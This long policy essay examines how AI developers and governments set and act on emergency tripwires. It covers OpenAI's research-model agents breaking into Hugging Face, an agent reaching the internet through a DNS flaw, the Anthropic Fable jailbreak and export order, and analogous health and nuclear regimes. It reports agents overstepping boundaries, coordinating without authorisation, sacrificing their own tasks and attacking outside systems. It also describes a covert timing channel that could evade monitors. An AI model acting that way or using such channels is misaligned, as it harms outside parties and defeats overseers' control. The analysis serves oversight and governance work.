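The shutdown took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had closed the workloads that used the research model and closely related models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI had begun stopping the tests eight and a half days after agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

### Whether any tripwire covered it

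OpenAI's framework barely covered this situation. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cyber capability, and a High rating requires safeguards before release. OpenAI was never going to release the research model, so that rule did not apply to it. The stricter rule for Critical models did not apply either, because OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating.

In hindsight, the attack looks much like the second way of reaching Critical. Agents found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack on real companies without human direction. But the threshold describes what "the model" can do, and METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A developer that tests one agent at a time could rate a model as High and miss what several hundred copies can do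 together.

OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the research model could do.

Two other documents were more relevant. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion for models covered by the EU's AI Act, defined the risk of loss of control two months before the break-in. The company's published timeline of the incident gives no sign that responders used it. OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but when it published its technical report at the end of August, it was still developing the list of model behaviours that would require staff to escalate. The examples it gave were attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents,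 and breaches of other companies' security. Staff had seen the first two by the end of June.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company has accepted that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals, and claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible, but OpenAI tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so they may do better on it than on something new.

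The alarm on 27 June worked, and the responders understood much of what they saw, but they let the run continue because nothing obliged them to stop it. Better detection would not have been enough. A rule that a run must stop unless someone can show the alarm is false would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue.

Nearly everything known about that decision comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators had good access to evidence about the agents. They spent six days at the company, read unredacted transcripts, and accepted free computing credits but no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and METR judged that the company had left no important redactions unexplained. But the investigators were studying the agents, and the company's response was outside their scope. In its first public account, posted on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its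 security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warnings of May and June.

### The pauses that followed

After the discovery, OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

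OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains part of the August pause. It gave the company grounds to pause work on Astra once Critical capability was a possibility. The framework had no such rule for the other models, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company worked out the security requirements for restarting while training was already on hold. The pause was therefore largely ad hoc, and it went further than the written promises required.

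There had been an earlier pause that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes OpenAI's internal trial of a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model after employees saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. As in the later case, people noticed a problem that no existing test had been designed to find.

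On 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had taken similar steps, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had also taken unauthorised actions against outside systems, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Neither Anthropic's thresholds nor its duties to delay required these steps, so it appears to have acted on its own judgement.

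By September, OpenAI had a written rule for events. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This deadline applies to the decision itself and is separate from the 30 minutes that the monitors have to raise an alarm.

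The rule was soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a mistake in the settings for looking up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI's timings in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours.

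If this alarm was one of the severe ones that the rule covers, the responders missed their deadline by a wide margin. An agent reaching the internet from a supposedly closed environment seems to qualify, but that account doesn't include OpenAI's rating of the alarm. Detection had improved greatly since July, when, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face hack a week after it happened, and the delay now came from the human decision.

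OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which the 30-minute rule did not require. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. They found no easy way to reach the internet without alerting the monitors, but they did find previously unknown flaws and ways out of the virtual computers. OpenAI ended the September pause after 11 days and restarted frontier training on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

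In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back to give itself more time to meet its safety standards. In August it had announced stricter requirements for models' behaviour, but it did not publish the result a model must achieve. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard or whether managers looked at the results and decided against a release.

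### What OpenAI wrote down afterwards

Besides the safety reviews between stages, OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 set out rules for models still in research. These include the clearest event tripwire in the developer procedures discussed here. 日本時事新聞 reported that if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the work automatically.

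OpenAI also built Control Room, a central switch for stopping research models. The Russian-language outlet The Insider explained how it works in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces output. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

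If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models produce no output until it is working again. The published frameworks lack this kind of default rule, although this one covers a failure of Control Room and not a failure of people to decide. To address the second problem, OpenAI was building a system in August to end tests automatically when the staff it pages do not answer within a short time.

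Software can check the rule about internet access by examining network traffic. OpenAI does not have to infer from tests what a model could do, as it had to with Astra, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is, so OpenAI can automate the order to stop. The response is also much narrower than the months of extra security that a Critical rating brings, because this tripwire ends only one job and people then decide what should happen next.

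The tripwire works only where the forbidden act is never allowed. Once a model leaves research, employees use it for ordinary work, and it may browse the internet, read the company's Slack messages and change its source code. Reaching the internet is then no longer evidence of a problem. The monitors have to distinguish an assistant emailing a supplier from one sending that supplier a confidential file, which again requires judgement.

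Some dangerous behaviour would not trigger it even during research. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's test agents found a way to pass messages by altering data in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load. Agents could use such a channel to coordinate without the internet. OpenAI has added checks for attempts to collaborate, but these also depend on recognising what the agents are doing.

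The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitor gives the order. On 20 September that order took hours to come, so a faster switch alone would have made little difference. The monitors' new power to stop a job without waiting for staff matters more.

OpenAI has written down the condition for stopping a job but has been less precise about when restrictions should end. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that the company had not described those improvements.

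### The cases compared

| Case | Was there a written condition? | Did events meet it? | Did the company respond as written? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, for help with weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | Yes | Safeguards ready at release |
| OpenAI: Astra, August to September 2026 | Yes, for cyberattacks | Uncertain on 7 August; yes by 1 September | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgement | First restrictions within a day; rating after 25 more days |
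| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No clear one for the agents' behaviour | Does not apply | Staff improvised | 22 days from the June alarm to the first stop; eight and a half from the break-in |
| OpenAI: training pause announced in August 2026 | Only for Astra | Possibly, for Astra | It went further than the framework required | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic: halt of external cyber evaluations, summer 2026 | No cyber threshold in its policy | Does not apply | Apparently ad hoc | Several weeks |
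| OpenAI: internet access on 20 September 2026 | Yes for stopping the job; no for the wider pause | Probably | Late for the job; ad hoc for the pause | Two and a half hours for the job; 11 days for the pause |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Safety standards without a published pass mark | OpenAI judged that the model fell short | It held the model back | Still on hold in mid-November |

Written conditions shaped what the companies did when they were judging whether a model might be too capable. In both of those cases, the developer had time to test and prepare, and could still release the model soon afterwards. When a system had already done something wrong, the people in charge mostly decided for themselves what to do. OpenAI's pauses in August and September went further than its framework required, but on 27 June the same freedom allowed a compromised test to continue, two weeks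 before the attack on Hugging Face.

The sample is small, with seven cases from two companies, and it depends on what became public. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July attack when OpenAI learned of its own part in it, so some version of the story would have become public anyway. If a developer crossed one of its own thresholds and continued without telling anyone outside the company, the case would probably not appear in the table. OpenAI now allows any employee to propose an incident for publication, but if colleagues disagree, its own Safety Advisory Group decides.

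## When may a government step in at home, and what happened when one did without a stated condition?

If a developer misjudges an incident, only an authority with legal power over the developer can overrule the decision. Recent AI laws mostly entitle governments to be told about incidents, and less often let them stop a model. In an emergency, an official may therefore receive a report without gaining any authority to act on it.

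### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report every "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
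- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

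Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four conditions require that harm has already happened, so a break-in that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might not qualify.

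The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four conditions but allows only 72 hours. The clock can also start sooner, because it runs from when a developer knows enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company gains no time by putting off its conclusion. As codified, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes formerly voluntary promises legally binding, although the company still writes them and can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Specific promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. For example, a developer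 can break the law by taking an hour to stop a suspect training run if it promised to do so within 30 minutes, but not if it set no time limit.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a broader definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that developers can follow to show compliance, sets numerical deadlines for these reports.

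| Rule | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU Code of Practice: disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
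| EU Code of Practice: death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice: other serious harm | 15 days |

All these deadlines are for telling an authority. None of them is a deadline for bringing the system under control.

### Who can order a stop

Neither California nor New York can order a developer to switch off a model because of an incident. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York comes closer, since it bars large developers from operating a frontier model there unless they file a statement of their owners and contacts. But that ban applies only when the statement is missing, regardless of how safe or dangerous the model is.

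The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the company fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The conditions for using this power are loose. The Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. Withdrawal is more drastic, but the Act requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a formal alert, but it sets no deadline for the Commission to act on one.

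China's approach deals more directly with emergency response. In 2025 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a response guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide grades incidents by severity and divides the work into four phases: preparation, monitoring and warning, emergency handling, and review. The guide is advisory, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious.

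The US federal government had chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order under which developers could offer the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* noted that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models already on the market.

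### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with additional AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests.

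On the evening of 11 June, Amazon warned administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that in a call at 1 p.m. the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.

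At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in Business Standard, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

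The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but they lost access that night too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Checking individual accounts would not have been enough, because other businesses had built the models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee of such a business could be using a restricted model indirectly.

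### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation about military intelligence, lets Commerce require a company to get a licence for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce does this through an "is informed" letter, which binds one company as soon as it arrives and requires no public consultation.

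The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. The law firm also doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology. A bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that authority.

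Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Someone with enough patience can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules do not treat giving that running version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

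Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal position more plausible. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so they might cover a model's answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. This would support controlling dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

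### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

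Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what people defending computer systems normally ask. The government did not publish an analysis of its own with the order, so outsiders had nothing to compare with Anthropic's.

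The sides also disagree about whether the order was avoidable. Tom's Hardware reported Sacks as saying that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained only a demand to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Each account may be partly right, because a company can refuse to withdraw a product at 90 minutes' notice and still be willing to repair it.

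### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to let its foreign employees use it. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, though only for users the government had vetted.

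Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Sacks had said the administration wanted them lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. By 30 June, the company had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The settlement included more than the patch. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic thus made promises about models it had not yet released to end an order prompted by one jailbreak. Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances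 changed, as *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) also reported.

Anthropic says it promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same policy. At the White House's request, it limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Although this was only a request, OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. It objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The wider release followed in July.

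### The arguments for and against the order

The government could claim that it had to act fast. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, each day of delay would have helped attackers. Commerce issued its order within a day of Amazon's warning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

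There were also reasons for secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers. Companies might be less willing to warn officials about problems with a partner's product if the officials made those warnings public. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

These arguments justify only part of what the government did. The need for speed can explain the first day of the order better than the eighteenth. The need for secrecy can explain why the public did not see the evidence, but it is a weaker reason for withholding details from Anthropic, which had to repair the fault. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

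The lack of a published condition made matters worse. Anthropic had notified the government before the launch, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported the company's claim that it had received explicit approval. After the order, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. This resembles a capability tripwire, but the official spoke anonymously, when the models were already offline, and gave no test for whether a model had reached that level.

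On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick asking for the missing details: what evidence the department required, whether it had held other models to the same standard, what would end the restrictions and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, almost no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

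Because the government had stated no condition to check the June order against, it was also hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as a continuation of that dispute. Sacks denied any connection.

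### What a published tripwire would have changed

The US government has since added procedures without stating when it would stop a model. The June executive order gave agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, and Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on releases. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee among its terms. The accord is voluntary, and none of the reported terms sets a condition for government intervention.

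Mayer Brown described a way to set a threshold under existing law. Once the Commerce Department has identified the abilities that worry it, it could add them to a holding category of the export control list, so that every developer would know the threshold. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on another part of a possible rule, a proposed scale that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

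Suppose Commerce had published a rule in May, based on the first of these criteria, that a developer must suspend a model if a jailbreak gives users a serious offensive ability that no widely available model provides. Under this rule, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, has 48 hours to decide whether that has happened. The model's cyber functions stay off until it decides, and any suspension ends when the center confirms a fix.

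On 12 June, the center would have tried Amazon's prompts on other models. If Anthropic's results are correct, those models would have matched Fable 5 and the restriction would have ended within two days. If the government's fears were justified, the government would have gained evidence for keeping the model suspended. In either case, most users could have kept using Fable 5 for other work, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

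If the official's "Mythos level" had been a published tripwire, testers could have checked the product against it before the launch on 9 June. The argument might then have delayed the launch instead of removing a product that customers already relied on.

A published tripwire would not have stopped the two sides from disagreeing about how serious an ability has to be, or made it possible to sort users by nationality overnight. With one in place, developers would know when Commerce will probably intervene, but as long as the department can send another letter without meeting a stated condition, its power to intervene at other times is not limited. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

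## How have other international regimes set tripwires and dealt with a body that stalls?

The US government could take two models offline within a day because it had legal power over the company that ran them. No one has that kind of power over states, so a treaty has to settle in advance who may declare an emergency and what happens if that person or body does nothing. Governments have tried to do this for epidemics, nuclear accidents, oil spills and sanctions, and some proposals for AI treaties borrow from those arrangements.

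### Epidemics: a list and four questions

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers the International Health Regulations, which require nearly every country to report dangerous outbreaks. The current version dates from 2005, and WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text with the amendments governments agreed in June 2024.

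The simpler of the two tripwires in the Regulations is a list of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. A government must report even a single case. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

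If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Governments must always apply the questions to diseases known to spread fast across borders, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola.

Suppose a hospital finds a dozen patients with severe pneumonia, including two of its own nurses, and no test can identify the cause. The guidance attached to the questions treats cases among health staff as a sign of serious impact, and an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event. That makes two yes answers, so the government must notify WHO even if no patient has been abroad. In 2024 governments also named clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause among the events that officials must assess.

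The list leaves little to argue about once a laboratory has confirmed the disease, whereas the questions depend on judgement. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office responsible for notifying WHO must report a listed disease within 24 hours of confirmation, after the health department signs off. For anything else, the office first judges the likely international impact with the help of disease experts.

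The 24-hour limit in the Regulations starts once the government itself has assessed the event, so a government that assesses slowly has more time. To limit this delay, the Regulations require each country to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

If a government says nothing, WHO may use reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. It must then ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information is available. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, WHO should tell other countries what it knows when the risk is large enough to justify this. Before 2024, the rules only allowed WHO to do so. Other governments must also, as far as practicable, report infected travellers or contaminated goods arriving from abroad within 24 hours.

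WHO used this route at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, it noticed a statement about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January. China replied late, but WHO had learned enough from the website to know what to ask about.

### Who declares an epidemic an emergency

A notification only informs WHO. WHO's director-general then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

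If the director-general thinks such an emergency is under way, he consults the country concerned. If they do not agree within 48 hours, he asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for its view and then decides. The country may present its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting. Neither the country nor the committee can veto a declaration.

These rules work well when a government obstructs but less well when the director-general hesitates, because the 48 hours begin only once he believes there is an emergency and has consulted the country. The Regulations set no deadline for reaching that belief, and they do not provide for an automatic declaration of emergency if he does not decide.

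The Ebola epidemic of 2014 exposed this gap. WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea in March, and the disease soon reached Liberia and then Sierra Leone. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. The Emergency Committee did not meet until August, and the director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, about four and a half months after the first announcement. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then. Ebola was one of the diseases that officials always had to assess, so the tripwire for notification had worked. The delay came at the next step, where one official, the director-general, had to decide whether to declare an emergency and had no deadline.

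The committee met early in the COVID-19 outbreak, on 22 and 23 January 2020, but its members split over whether the outbreak was already an international emergency. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one until 30 January, after the committee had met again and changed its advice. In that week confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 to nearly 8,000. But many governments did little in the weeks after the declaration, so declaring a week earlier might have changed less than one would expect from these figures.

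Tedros could have declared the emergency on 23 January, because the committee only advises. In July 2022 he declared one for mpox when the committee again failed to reach a consensus. The rules were the same in both years, so the outcomes differed because he used his discretion differently.

A declaration allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers, but these are "non-binding advice" and expire after three months unless he extends them. The 2024 changes created a higher grade, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that also threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Some members of the COVID-19 committee had wanted a lower grade for an outbreak that is worrying but not yet an emergency. Governments did not add one, so an official who is unsure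 still has to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing.

### Going further than WHO advises

A country that thinks WHO is too slow or too lenient can act on its own. Article 43 of the Regulations lets it take health measures that protect its people at least as well as WHO's recommendations would. For example, it may close its airports to flights from an affected region even if WHO advises against travel restrictions.

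The country must base its decision on scientific principles and the available evidence, or on other available information if the evidence is insufficient. The measure may not restrict traffic more than a reasonably available alternative that would give the protection the country seeks. If the country turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours of starting the measure. It must review the measure within three months.

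WHO shares the government's reasons for the measure with other countries and may ask the government to reconsider, but it cannot order the government to stop. A country harmed by the measure may ask for consultations, but an arbitrator can rule only if both countries accept arbitration.

On 31 January 2020, a day after WHO recommended against restricting travel, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Article 43 of the International Health Regulations allowed the US government to go further than WHO advised, provided that milder measures such as testing or quarantine would not have achieved the level of protection it wanted. Some lawyers argued that bans of this kind failed that condition, but nobody had the authority to settle the argument.

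This freedom can hurt the country that reports first. South African scientists announced the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments had stopped flights from southern Africa. If honest reporting leads to a travel ban, the next government may wait a little longer to report. The duty to give reasons somewhat restrains hasty measures, but the reporting country may lose its tourists before anyone examines those reasons.

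### Nuclear accidents: the state at fault judges

On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured unusually high radiation. A reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government admitted this only after Sweden pressed it for an explanation, and no treaty required it to warn its neighbours.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl accident. It came into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

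The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, sets an event tripwire with four conditions. An accident must occur at a civilian or other listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste site or a shipment of nuclear fuel. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The material must have crossed a border, or might do so, and the release must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

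When all this is true, the country where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries the accident may affect. It must promptly add what it knows about the cause, the amount and height of the release, the weather and the likely course of the radioactive cloud. Each party also keeps a contact point open at all hours.

The convention sets no numerical threshold for "significant" and no number of hours for "forthwith". The government responsible for the facility therefore makes the first judgement about its own accident. If it decides that the cloud will be harmless abroad, it has no duty to notify anyone. It may still give a warning, but it has reason to stay silent, because a warning invites criticism and perhaps claims for damages.

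Such a silence followed in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The amounts were too small to harm people there. No country had reported an accident, and when the IAEA asked its members, none said it was the source. French radiation experts traced the cloud to a region between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied that any of its nuclear plants was responsible. Later studies pointed to Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that processes spent nuclear fuel. The Russian government has not accepted this.

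Even if those studies are right, it is uncertain whether Russia broke the convention. Its officials could argue that the release was never large enough to matter for safety in another country, and the measurements in Europe would support them. Others could argue that the condition covers a release that "could" be significant, so a government has to judge by what it knows at the time, before the wind has diluted the cloud. The dispute is hard to resolve because the necessary evidence is inside the plant.

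Under the convention, the IAEA's main job in an accident is to pass on the notification it receives and any further information. Unlike WHO, it has no procedure for demanding that a government verify an outside report within 24 hours. It can ask, as it did in 2017, but a denial has no consequence under the convention.

Legal remedies are slow too. If two countries cannot settle a dispute over the convention within a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A country can opt out of both when it joins, and China did so, according to the IAEA's list of reservations.

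The monitoring stations limited the harm that the failure to notify could do. Anyone with a suitable filter can detect radioactive particles, and scientists can use weather records to trace them back. Governments in western Europe therefore learned within days that the cloud was not dangerous to their own people. Independent monitoring can replace part of a missing notification, but in this case it could not supply what only the operator knew: what had failed, whether it might fail again, and how much radiation people near the source had received.

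### Oil spills: the threatened state judges

Under the law of oil spills, the country that a spill might harm is the first to judge whether to act. On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon, registered in Liberia and carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. Salvage crews tried to pull it free, but the ship began to break up and its oil reached the beaches. On 28 March British aircraft started bombing the wreck to burn off the remaining oil.

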